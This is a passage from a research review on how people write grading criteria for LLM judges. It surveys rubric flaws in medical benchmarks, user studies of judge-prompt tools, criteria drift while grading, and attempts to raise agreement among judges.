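In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. They split the bundled criteria into equal parts and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and the judge. Scores rose by 19 points on conversations with "all of" criteria, because splitting those criteria let answers earn partial credit.

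The ranking of six models stayed the same because every model faced the same rubrics, so a developer can still use the average to choose between two chatbots. But if a chatbot scores 60% on heart problems and 45% on skin problems, the gap may only reflect how the physicians who wrote the skin criteria bundled them. ClinConsensus's fixed number of criteria per case doesn't solve this, because 30 criteria can be easy to meet in one case and hard in another.

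With thousands of criteria, some will also be wrong, and few people will check each one. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 28 contradicted the relevant guideline and 67 had no support in it. A language model did most of the comparing, with manual checks, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, so the figure of 28 is unreliable. Guidelines don't cover everything, and a physician may have good reasons for a criterion that no guideline supports.

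Dixit and Hosseini report a far higher rate of flaws. A majority of five LLMs labelled 55.9% of the same benchmark's criteria "misaligned or rigid", meaning that they grade the wrong thing or are needlessly strict. This figure is probably much too high, because the five models agreed poorly on which criteria had the flaw, and Aich and colleagues found that a strong model reported such flaws where there were none. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a mixture of sound rubrics and ones they had deliberately damaged. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics, and two-thirds of the rubrics it called misaligned were not.

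Individual rubrics can also have the wrong weights. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more points to less essential requirements. But the "expert panel" that decided what was essential consisted of five personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so the result may partly reflect disagreement between GPT-5.5 and the people who wrote the rubrics.

### What clusters buy

Criteria for clusters of similar cases avoid many of these problems. The chatbot's author could write one criterion for emergencies ("tells the user to call an ambulance before giving any other advice") and one for questions about diet ("suggests at least three changes"). Applying these criteria leads to the verdicts the author wanted on the ambulance and butter answers, and the author can reuse them to grade answers to new questions. With a few dozen criteria instead of thousands, several people can check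 each one on many answers, as HealthBench's physicians did with the consensus criteria. Scores within a cluster are also easier to compare, because all the answers are graded by the same standard.

Sharing criteria across a cluster of questions saves work but adds two risks. A person or program has to assign each question to a cluster, and a wrong assignment means the judge applies the wrong standard. An error in a shared criterion also affects every case in the cluster rather than just one.

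Clusters can also be too broad. The woman at the rural health post is facing an emergency, but there may be no ambulance. Under the physicians' criteria for her case, a response can suggest an ambulance, local help, or private transport if it is safe. An author could widen the cluster's criterion to "arranges the fastest safe transport to a hospital", or keep the ambulance rule and write a separate criterion for places without ambulances.

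Rubrics from similar questions can also help a model write criteria for a new question. Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B look up the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar questions before writing its own. The rank correlation with scores from the physicians' criteria rose to 0.545, compared with 0.466 when the 20 rubrics came from random questions. The new criteria were more specific but overlapped more. For the labour question, one criterion rewarded urging a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and another penalised failing to do so, so the same advice counted twice.

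## What do people write when they write their own evaluation prompts?

Researchers, examiners or physicians wrote nearly all the criteria in the experiments so far. In everyday use, an LLM judge's criteria come from someone with less time, such as an engineer who types a description and looks at the grades. Several research groups have watched people do this. Their studies are small, and few check whether the finished judge agrees with the person who wrote its prompt, but they are the best evidence on what people write and where they get stuck.

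### A blank box and one headline task

Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight data scientists and engineers while they tried EvaluLLM, a prototype from IBM Research. Each had to set up a judge that would find the best language model for writing news headlines. The judge compared headlines in pairs and ranked the models by how often their headlines won. The researchers deliberately provided only an empty text box for the criteria, to see what people would type.

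All eight participants had evaluated language models in the past year, but some still found it hard to write criteria. One said that it was difficult to phrase criteria so that the model would understand them, and that it could also be "hard in your own mind" to work out what makes a headline good. A better interface can help people phrase their criteria, but it can't do much for someone who hasn't decided what a good headline is. Another participant struggled because he had to write his criteria before seeing any headlines.

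Participants typically named each criterion, defined it and assigned it a score. They tended to start with accuracy and leave style for later. One participant called the free text box "too simple" and asked for templates to edit. Some also wrote out a whole grading procedure, step by step, although the tool already handled that.

EvaluLLM can calculate how often the judge agrees with the user, but the paper reports no agreement rates. Its evidence is what eight people said and typed during one task with ten test articles.

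### Fifteen practitioners, 131 evaluations

The IBM researchers later built EvalAssist, which gives criteria more structure. For direct assessment, the user fills in a form with a title, a description and the options the judge can choose from, such as "yes" and "no". For pairwise comparison, a short description is enough. The user can also enter the verdict they expect for each text, and the tool shows the judge's verdict and a brief explanation beside it.

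Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked 15 colleagues with experience of evaluating models to write criteria for three tasks:

| Task | Texts | What the criterion had to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Summaries of a news article | Which summaries the participant preferred |
| Email generation | Invitations to an office Christmas party | How inclusive the email was |
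| Question answering | A chatbot's answers to staff questions | Whether the answer was faithful to a company document |

Each participant did every task twice, once with direct assessment and once with pairwise comparison, and stopped when satisfied with the criterion. They could choose among four judges, all from 2024 or earlier: two sizes of Llama 3, Mixtral 8x7B and a version of Prometheus.

The 15 participants ran 131 evaluations in total, where one evaluation means running the judge once on the set of texts. Each participant had six tasks, making 90 tasks overall, so the average was under 1.5 runs per task. Direct assessment took 0.72 more runs per task than pairwise comparison, or roughly 1.8 against 1.1. Participants therefore almost never revised a pairwise criterion, and in direct assessment they reran the judge fewer than 40 times in total.

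The paper's figures on revisions are based on those few dozen reruns. In direct assessment, the most common change was making a definition more specific (37%), followed by switching to another judge (18%). The table gives examples of the changes people made, some from pairwise comparison.

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | The email mentions different cultures and their holidays | The same, and it uses terms such as "holiday" and "festive" instead of terms exclusive to one culture |
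| More general | The email is inclusive to all cultures, backgrounds, genders and so on | The email is inclusive to all cultures and backgrounds |
| Fewer options | Absolutely, somewhat, no | Yes, no |
| More options | Yes, no | Excellent, good, average, poor |
| Added exclusion | The summary is accurate and concise | The same, and it contains no invented data |

A more specific criterion isn't always clearer. The full version of the first example requires the email to mention holidays such as Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali. The added sentence requires it to avoid terms exclusive to one culture, and "Christmas" is such a term. Because of the revision, a judge now has to decide which instruction takes priority.

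Participants also wrote instructions that conflicted with how the tool worked. Some told the judge to review each summary independently of the others, even though it was doing pairwise comparison. Ashktorab and colleagues think people added such instructions because they couldn't see the rest of the prompt. This could also explain the grading procedures that people typed into EvaluLLM. If so, showing users the full prompt would be an easy fix.

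### What "inclusive" turned out to mean

One of the emails in the study invites staff to a "Multicultural Holiday Celebration". It mentions Christmas trees, menorahs, Kwanzaa candleholders and Diwali lamps, and proposes a gift exchange with a $20 limit. The table lists four things participants thought "inclusive" required. The verdicts are those a judge would reach on this email by reading each requirement literally, not results from the study.

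| Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The email mentions many cultures' holidays | Pass |
| The email mentions no particular culture, race or gender | Fail |
| The email favours no religion and uses no denominational words | Fail |
| The gift budget is within 40 dollars | Pass |

The participant who wrote about the budget was thinking of financial inclusion, since an expensive gift exchange leaves out people who can't afford it. This is a thoughtful reading that no judge would guess from "inclusive" alone. The criterion is also very precise, because the judge only has to find a number and compare it with 40. But it would pass an invitation to a Christmas church service with a ten-dollar gift exchange. If the participant also cares about religion, the judge can apply the criterion perfectly and still disagree with them about which emails are inclusive.

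People also disagree like this about simpler qualities. In *MetricMate* (2025), Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people, most of them software engineers, the same 50 exchanges and asked them to write criteria for a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. One wanted the chatbot to get to the point and skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well". Two others counted such remarks in its favour, as a sign of empathy.

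Criteria vary partly with who writes them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from domain experts, ordinary users and language models in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions, while ordinary users cared more about presentation and whether they could use the answer. The models mostly wrote procedural checks on whether a response did what the prompt asked. A company that wants a judge for dietary advice would probably get quite different rubrics from its dietitian, its customers and a chatbot, even though each rubric could be clear.

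### Too narrow, or left to the judge

Ashktorab and colleagues report that participants tended to make their criteria more and more specific to the text in front of them. For an article about the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*, one participant required the summary to describe the dress "with details of price and date". Good summaries of any other article would fail this criterion. The participant evidently wanted summaries to include the key facts of a sale. A criterion such as "If the article reports a sale, the summary gives the price and the date" would have expressed that and also applied to other auctions.

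Another participant, writing a criterion for faithfulness to the travel policy, asked whether the employee had claimed only the fare the policy allows. That criterion applies to only one question, about upgrading a flight. It is also about what the employee did, whereas the task was to check whether the chatbot's answer followed the document.

The set-up made narrow criteria likely. Participants wrote each summary criterion while looking at a single article, could stop as soon as they were satisfied, and never had to use the criterion on anything else. They could therefore get the right grades quickly by describing the right answer.

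Other participants wrote vaguer criteria, such as "The email is inclusive" or "Which is the best summary?". Some seem to have trusted the judge to decide what "inclusive" or "best" meant. Ashktorab and colleagues write that this vagueness can also lead to poor results, and recommend criteria between the two extremes.

That advice is sensible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The paper doesn't count how many people wrote criteria that were too narrow or too vague. It calls the narrowing "a consistent tendency", while a shorter paper on the same tool, also titled *EvalAssist*, by Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025), attributes it to "some users". (By then more than 700 people at the company had used the tool, but the shorter paper gives no figures on what they wrote.)

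The researchers also didn't run the narrow criteria on other articles. That hardly matters for the Vivien Leigh criterion, which would clearly fail, but the lack of testing matters more for the vague criteria. In several of the experiments on adding detail, a judge given only the name of a quality agreed with people about as well as one given a full description, so "The email is inclusive" may have worked better than its wording suggests.

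Participants also chose how much to write. Even if those with detailed criteria had agreed more with the judge, it might have been because they were more careful or had easier texts. A better test would be to randomly assign participants to write a short or a detailed criterion, have each grade new texts by hand, and compare those grades with the judge's.

The agreement data are also inconclusive. After each task, participants recorded whether they agreed with the judge. Agreement differed somewhat between tasks, mainly between question answering and emails, with a p-value of 0.08. This means that if the task had no effect on agreement, a difference at least this large would still appear about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

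The paper's conclusion states that agreement was stronger in direct assessment than in pairwise comparison, and takes this as a sign that clear criteria are important. The results section reports no such difference. It does report that participants ran more evaluations in direct assessment (p = 0.003) and found the judge's explanations more helpful there, but neither finding measures agreement.

### When the author moves towards the judge

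Some participants in the EvalAssist study raised their agreement with the judge by changing their own expected verdict instead of the criterion, often after reading the judge's explanation.

In a screenshot in the paper, a user expects one of four summaries to pass and the other three to fail. The judge fails all four, so it agrees with the user on 75% of them, but kappa is 0, as it is for any judge that gives every text the same grade. The judge's explanation for the disputed summary is that it merely copies the start of the article. If the user finds this convincing and changes the expected verdict to a fail, agreement rises to 100%, even though neither the criterion nor the judge's verdicts have changed.

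The user may have been right to change the expected grade. One participant said that the judge was "more accurate than me" on a faithfulness criterion the participant had written, and that it exposed gaps in a quick first assessment. People can check faithfulness against the document, so they can find out whether the judge caught a real mistake. Correcting such a mistake brings the expected grades closer to what the criterion's author intended.

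Authors have no comparable way to check whether an email is "inclusive", so a fluent paragraph about why it isn't may persuade them to accept the judge's reading. The paper doesn't report how many people changed their expected verdicts, or on which tasks, so we can't tell how much of the final agreement came from such changes. Anyone who uses agreement to measure whether a criterion has improved should keep the grades they gave before they saw the judge's.

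One participant didn't give in, complaining that the judge "didn't enforce my criteria" and that several rounds of rewording couldn't fix its shortcomings. That may well be true, as the judges were fairly weak. In 35% of the evaluations, the tool detected that a verdict depended on the order in which the judge saw the options or texts. At least one participant responded by simplifying and rephrasing the criterion, although the problem may have been the judge.

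### People who don't evaluate models for a living

The best evidence on whether people can get a judge to match their own standard comes from a study of social media users. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people who don't program each mark which of 100 comments on political YouTube videos they would want removed. Each person then spent up to 15 minutes on each of three ways of building a filter: labelling examples to train a classifier, writing rules, and prompting a language model. The prompted model is in effect an LLM judge with two grades, "keep" and "remove". Because the same person labelled the comments and wrote the prompt, the study measures how well the judge agrees with the prompt's author, which almost none of the other studies do.

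Prompting generally produced the best filters in the least time. These filters were better because they caught more of the comments the person wanted removed. The share of removed comments that the person did want removed was about the same for every method.

But the prompts often stopped improving on both measures within the first five minutes, though people kept trying. They added examples of comments the filter had got wrong, or rewrote their prompts to look more like rules. Wang and colleagues conclude that people had trouble conveying their finer preferences to the model.

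There are at least three possible reasons for the plateau:

- **People ran out of words.** Participants whose preferences were strong but hard to define found labelling easier than describing. In the hospital chatbot study, one person pointed to a reply containing "it sucks" as a bad one, paused, and could say only that the replies "should not be like that".
- **The model didn't follow the words.** The study is from 2024, and current models may do better with the same prompts.
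- **The labels were inconsistent.** Someone who would mark the same comment differently on another day has set a target that no prompt can hit.

A better model would remove only the second reason. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because people changed their prompts in many ways at once.

Experienced users have the same difficulty. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people who use LLM judges at work refine a scoring prompt through a chat window, for tasks such as grading essays and screening job applicants. After each message, the tool rewrote the prompt and scored every text again. One participant said, "I don't know how to phrase this." Another wanted to change the scores of a few texts, but found that the model had rescored everything. A third expected a sweeping change, but it "ended up touching very few candidates". One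 wanted a hard rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5, which the tool couldn't enforce.

If people can't predict which texts a new sentence will affect, fixing one grade may well make others wrong. This may partly explain why the comment filters stopped improving, although neither study tests it.

Chopra and colleagues also measured how much a short prompt can miss by comparing brief scoring prompts they wrote for three datasets with the detailed rubrics and guidelines that came with the data. The figures show how often the judge gave exactly the same score as the human experts.

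| Task | Texts | Short prompt | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of simulated patients' injuries (1–4) | 86 | 36% | 78% |
| Persuasiveness of essays (1–6) | 500 | 12% | 41% |
| Relevance of products to a search (0–2) | 500 | 54% | 56% |

The rubric more than doubled agreement on injuries and more than tripled it on essays, but made almost no difference for products. That fits the idea that detail helps most when the judge can't infer the graders' standard from the name of a quality. Researchers wrote these short prompts, though, and an emergency doctor might have included more of the rubric in a first attempt.

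### Editing criteria that a model wrote

People who struggle to write criteria from scratch could start from a draft instead. Chopra and colleagues built a tool called Attune, in which a language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one. The tool turns those reasons into a list of criteria that the user can edit. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it on texts from their own fields. Most accepted the criteria quickly. Some added one or two, some deleted one to three, and the experts rarely went back to the criteria after a first look.

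The Attune users were good at spotting criteria that were too narrow. One deleted a criterion about indemnity clauses because it applied to only one of the lease agreements, and another removed two that rewarded essays for using overly specific examples. The EvalAssist participants wrote such narrow criteria themselves. Perhaps narrowness is easier to notice in somebody else's wording, but the Attune users also had many texts in front of them, which would make it obvious when a criterion applied to only one.

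Their confidence in the list is harder to justify. Some participants added a criterion of their own, saw that it came out false for every text, and took this as reassurance that the original list was complete. But the judge could equally have misunderstood the new criterion. One participant spent time working out what the model was counting under "Number of Relevant Examples". On average, the experts rated the quality of the scores at 4 out of 5, but each graded only three to eight texts by hand, which is too few to show whether the criteria matched their standards.

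A model can also comment on a rubric that a person has drafted. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 36 university students wrote rubrics from scratch for social media adverts and student speeches, and GPT-4.1 scored the drafts. One group got an overall score and a general comment. A second group got separate scores for how well the criteria suited the task, how distinct the levels were and how descriptive the wording was. The third group also got explanations of those scores and could replace their rubric with an improved version in one click.

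The third group's final rubrics scored 86.3 out of 100, against 79.7 and 78.4 for the others. But a GPT-4.1 judge awarded these points for the same three qualities that the feedback had told students to improve. A more general score showed a similar gap (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8), though it also came from a language model. Two writing tutors checked the model's grading of essays but not of rubrics. The students also didn't grade any adverts themselves, so a high-scoring rubric could still lead a judge to pass adverts that its author disliked.

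Bai and colleagues had six other people write a rubric, use it straight away to grade a piece of writing, and then revise it. One of them noticed that the judge's feedback under "Organization" included grammar corrections, and decided to narrow the criterion to structure alone. Another said that the immediate grading helped to "spot flaws in my rubric right away", but found it exhausting to think about the quality of the rubric and the essay at the same time.

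People seem to revise their criteria less when they can't test new wording. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a team building a chatbot. Domain experts reviewed the judge's ratings and made their criteria more descriptive, but they made only minor edits because they couldn't see how new wording would change the scores.

Being able to rerun the judge doesn't guarantee a better criterion, though. The change to "Organization" removed a meaning that the author never intended, and it would help with any essay. The sentence about Vivien Leigh's dress also came from someone who could rerun the judge, but it describes the answer to only one article.

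## Can people state their criteria before they have seen the outputs?

People can usually state only some of their criteria before they have seen the outputs. Those who write criteria for a judge tend to change them once they start reading what the model has produced. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and in *Who Validates the Validators?* they named it criteria drift. It makes it harder to check a judge against the intent of the person who wrote the criteria, because that person's standard may change during grading.

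### How EvalGen builds its checks

A developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs from it. Then:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes pass/fail criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. Developers can also write their own, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. A check is either a short Python program, which suits things like word counts, or a prompt for an LLM judge.
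3. While the tool runs the candidates on every output, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The tool alternates between outputs that look bad, going by the candidates' results so far, and outputs that look good.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the candidate that best matches the developer's grades. A report card then shows how close the match is.

The report card uses two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. The paper combines them into a single alignment score:

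alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses the criteria without asking anyone. Two of the researchers graded every output from two tasks: extracting notes from 84 doctor-patient conversations and writing descriptions of 100 products.

| Task and tool | Number of checks | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
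|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical notes, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Products, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Products, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught far more of the bad outputs than SPADE with fewer than half as many checks. It also used only 16 grades, while SPADE used all 100. The absolute figures are still unimpressive. A program that failed outputs at random half the time would have an alignment of 50%, but it would also fail half of the good outputs, so the 48.29% is better than it looks. EvalGen's Cohen's kappa is about 0.26 on the notes and 0.34 on the products, compared with 0.10 for SPADE on the products. An LLM judge checked only two of EvalGen's seven criteria, and Python programs checked the other five, so these results are weak evidence about LLM judges.

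### What happened when nine people graded

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The participants' own work was likely to be confidential, so the researchers gave them a ready-made task. GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags.

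Most of the nine participants were pleased with the criteria that GPT-4 suggested. But once they started grading, five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two participants, for example, had a criterion that the entities must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

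Every participant banned hashtags, but even this simpler-looking rule was ambiguous. Some outputs dropped the symbol and listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". One participant wanted Nike left out altogether, while another accepted it without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which checked for the "#" character. It matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and more grading wouldn't have helped the first participant, because all the candidate programs used the same interpretation of the rule. A third participant, unsure what to do about these cases, said "it's hard to know until you see it".

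The participants needed some idea of what counted as bad before they could grade an output, but they worked out what counted as bad by grading. Grading first didn't solve this problem. The two people who did so found it very useful, but at least one of them kept changing criteria afterwards.

The circle also affects the grades. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades. A check fitted to those grades would have reflected a standard the participant no longer held. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave an average answer of 3.8 out of 7, with answers from 1 to 6. The paper doesn't report measured agreement for them.

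Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before judging outputs. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from nine people who spent 40 minutes on somebody else's task. They had no history with it, and someone who has run a product for a year may know much better what they want. The team in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* is a counterexample of sorts. Its experts developed their criteria over earlier sessions, and trying the chatbot led to no major structural changes. (They had no way to test new wording, though.)

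Still, it is easy to believe that people refine their criteria as they see outputs. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a participant said that labelling borderline examples helped them "consider more detailed criteria". Teachers have long adjusted their marking schemes after reading the first scripts.

### A precise criterion that comes too early

If people learn their criteria by grading, precision can do harm when it comes too soon. Suppose the help-desk manager wants concise replies and, before reading any, writes "The reply has no more than 50 words". Then she reads three:

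| Reply | Words | Her criterion | Her verdict on reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the refund date | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the refund date after two sentences of pleasantries | 35 | Pass | Fail |
| Gives six steps for unlocking an account, all of them needed | 90 | Fail | Pass |

She objected to padding, not length, but she didn't know that until she saw a long reply with no padding. A judge would apply her word limit almost perfectly and still get two of its three verdicts wrong. With the vague instruction "the reply is concise", it might at least have passed the six-step reply.

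Comparing the judge's grades with the manager's own might not reveal the problem, because the two would agree if she had graded the test set by counting words.

### Writing criteria before and after

Szymanski and colleagues studied this question. Ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for three prompts in their field. They wrote a first set after reading only the prompt, then revised or added criteria after seeing three models' answers. People spent about 10 minutes on the first stage and 15 on the second.

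The experts wrote the most specific criteria, many of them before seeing any answers. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required recommendations with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One of the models produced a criterion requiring a "detailed assessment" of the added sugar, without setting a limit.

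People wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but on different topics. The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian for some of the topics.

| Topic | Before seeing answers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0 | 4.2 |
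| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

The dietitians had evidently taken readable answers for granted until they saw some that weren't. They also added criteria in response to mistakes. For example, when an answer to a question about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion against both.

Other added criteria came from what the answers already contained. After reading answers with clear lists, the same dietitian required "a bulleted list of foods beneath recommendations". The models did this more than anyone, and they rarely wrote criteria about what an answer had left out. One model turned an answer's comment about the sugar in a particular brand of cereal into a requirement. If the comment had been wrong, the criterion would have rewarded the error. Models and experts sometimes added opposite requirements. A teacher's criterion required a hint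 to stop after the first step, while a model's required a breakdown of the next steps.

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change in criteria is real drift and how much is overfitting to three answers. Their study can't answer this because everyone saw outputs before writing a second set, and there was no comparison group that didn't. Some of the dietitians might have thought of readability anyway, given another 15 minutes. The researchers also didn't give either set to a judge, so we don't know which would have produced better grades.

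They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, so that the criteria reflect professional standards rather than the quirks of one answer. One EvalGen participant instead wanted a tool that made everyone look at 20 examples first. Researchers have also criticized EvalLM, an older tool, for opposite reasons. Szymanski and colleagues object that it has people inspect outputs before their criteria are final, while Chopra and colleagues object that it makes people specify criteria up front.

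### Revising criteria with a model's help

EvalLM lets people change their criteria at any time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed it after interviewing eight people who write prompts for new applications. Several said they began with a few criteria and added more when they saw flaws they hadn't expected, a pattern later named criteria drift.

EvalLM shows outputs from two versions of a prompt side by side. A GPT-4 judge scores both on the user's criteria and explains its scores. A second component reviews the criteria and suggests rewording unclear ones, merging those that overlap, and splitting broad ones. One participant's criterion for explanations aimed at young children, "Engagingness", became "Simplicity" and "Creativity".

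Twelve people spent 35 minutes on each of two tasks, explaining science to a child and finding new angles on a news story. They had the full tool for one task. For the other, they had the same interface without the judge or the reviewer and graded outputs by hand.

| Average per participant | Full tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to criteria | 22.67 | 13.33 |
| Criteria at the end | 4.25 | 4.00 |
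| Own rating of how clear the criteria were (1–7) | 6.42 | 4.92 |
| Outputs evaluated | 20.42 | 10.08 |
| Versions of the prompt tested | 5.00 | 8.42 |

(The abstract says that people needed 59% fewer revisions to their prompts. The figures in the last row give a reduction of about 41%, and 59% is the share that remained.)

People changed their criteria a lot even when they worked by hand, so a model's suggestions aren't the only cause of drift. But with the full tool, 78.6% of the final criteria had gone through at least one suggested revision. Participants liked getting criteria they "couldn't think about" themselves, and one said the tool helped when they didn't really know what they needed. This help was useful, but it makes it harder to call the final criteria the participants' own. The clarity ratings don't resolve this, because people rated their own criteria, and the study didn't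 compare the judge's verdicts with the participants'.

In a separate test without participants, Kim and colleagues compared the GPT-4 judge with human votes on 19 writing and role-playing requests from MT-Bench. The judge agreed with the votes 63.9% of the time when it used general criteria, and 71.3% when the reviewer had split and refined those criteria for each request. When the judge was just asked which response was better, agreement was 69.9%, only 1.4 points lower than with the refined criteria. Because this difference is small and the voters hadn't written any of the criteria, the test is weak evidence that a model's revisions bring a judge closer to the criteria's author. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model's additions to experts' criteria made agreement considerably worse.

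### Did the standard exist before the grading?

When grading leads people to change a criterion, they may be putting into words a standard they already held, or they may have had no standard for such cases and made one up in response to what they saw.

The dietitian's ban on the paleo diet looks like discovery, since she surely disapproved of the diet beforehand and just hadn't expected an answer to recommend it. The bulleted list looks more like a criterion she formed by seeing the outputs. The criterion about proper nouns could be either. The two participants may always have been willing to accept one stray entity, or they may have relaxed the criterion because the model kept failing it.

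Which account is right matters a lot. Suppose a model picks three entities from each of 100 tweets. All three are proper nouns in 50 of the outputs, two are in another 30, and at most one is in the remaining 20. An author who requires all three to be proper nouns passes 50 outputs, but passes 80 after changing the rule to require only most of them. A judge that applied the original rule perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with the author's first grades and 0.4 with the final ones.

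If the author discovered the standard, the final grades are the right ones to use. The original rule expressed the author's intent poorly, and the judge applied it as written. If the author instead made the standard up along the way, there is no such reason to prefer the last version. A different model's outputs, or the same outputs in a different order, might have led to another rule. The first version may even be the better guide to what the author wanted before a mediocre model's outputs lowered their expectations, though it can't settle cases the author had never considered.

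This complicates the idea of intent as the standard an author would apply if they graded every text themselves. If grading changes the standard, the author might grade the first text differently after reading the last one. A second pass would help if the standard then stayed the same. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would, since new outputs keep arriving and people adapt to them. They compare this to a court, where no list of past cases settles all future ones.

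The largest body of evidence on moving standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. It also rose over time for individual voters, as far as an internet address can identify them, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

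These voters became stricter, while the participants with the proper-noun rule became more lenient. Both changes would make sense if people judge outputs against what they have recently come to expect from a model. But Chen and colleagues point out that voters may have raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws, and they can't tell which from their data. Noticing more flaws would be closer to discovery. The researchers also couldn't see the text of the prompts, so they could control for harder questions only through labels such as complexity and language.

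Some of what looks like drift may be ordinary inconsistency rather than discovery or invention. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their ratings were only moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.586). The average rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance, so the data don't establish the drift described in the title. One person's rating would have to change by more than about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. A developer who changes a few thumbs-down grades to thumbs-up may therefore not have changed standards. But inconsistency can't explain why someone rewrites "all" as "most" in a criterion.

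Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The apparent improvement vanished once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. This correction is noisy because it relies on a single idea per person.

In both studies, people's strictness seems to have changed more than what they valued. The researchers gave originality, clarity and the other qualities about the same weight in both rounds, and the Arena voters kept preferring the same models. If that holds for people who write criteria, an early criterion should be more reliable for ranking outputs than for deciding which ones pass. The manager's word limit would fail even at ranking, because it measured the wrong quality.

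## When does clearer wording fail to bring judges closer to people?

When several LLM judges disagree about a criterion, its wording probably allows more than one reading. A developer could find the clauses that cause most of the disagreement and rewrite them until the judges agree, without anyone having to grade by hand. Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this idea on three datasets in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Rewriting increased agreement among the judges on only one dataset, and it did not bring them closer to people.

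### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench and chat replies from the Topical-Chat part of USR. The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate clauses. (HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria stay as they are.)
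2. The judges apply every clause to a fifth of the texts and explain their verdicts.
3. A program counts how often each pair of judges disagrees about each clause. It selects the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half of them.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the texts that divided the judges and the judges' reasons. If the judges all passed one text and all failed another, the new clause includes the two as examples.

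The editor never saw a human grade. As a control, it also rewrote clauses that a program had picked at random from the rest. Each version of the rubrics had 23 rewritten clauses. Without the control, any improvement might have come from editing in general, since adding examples to any clause can raise agreement.

The judges then graded the remaining texts. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is measured by comparing the panel's average score (or its majority verdict, for HealthBench) with the human grades.

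| Dataset | Agreement | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
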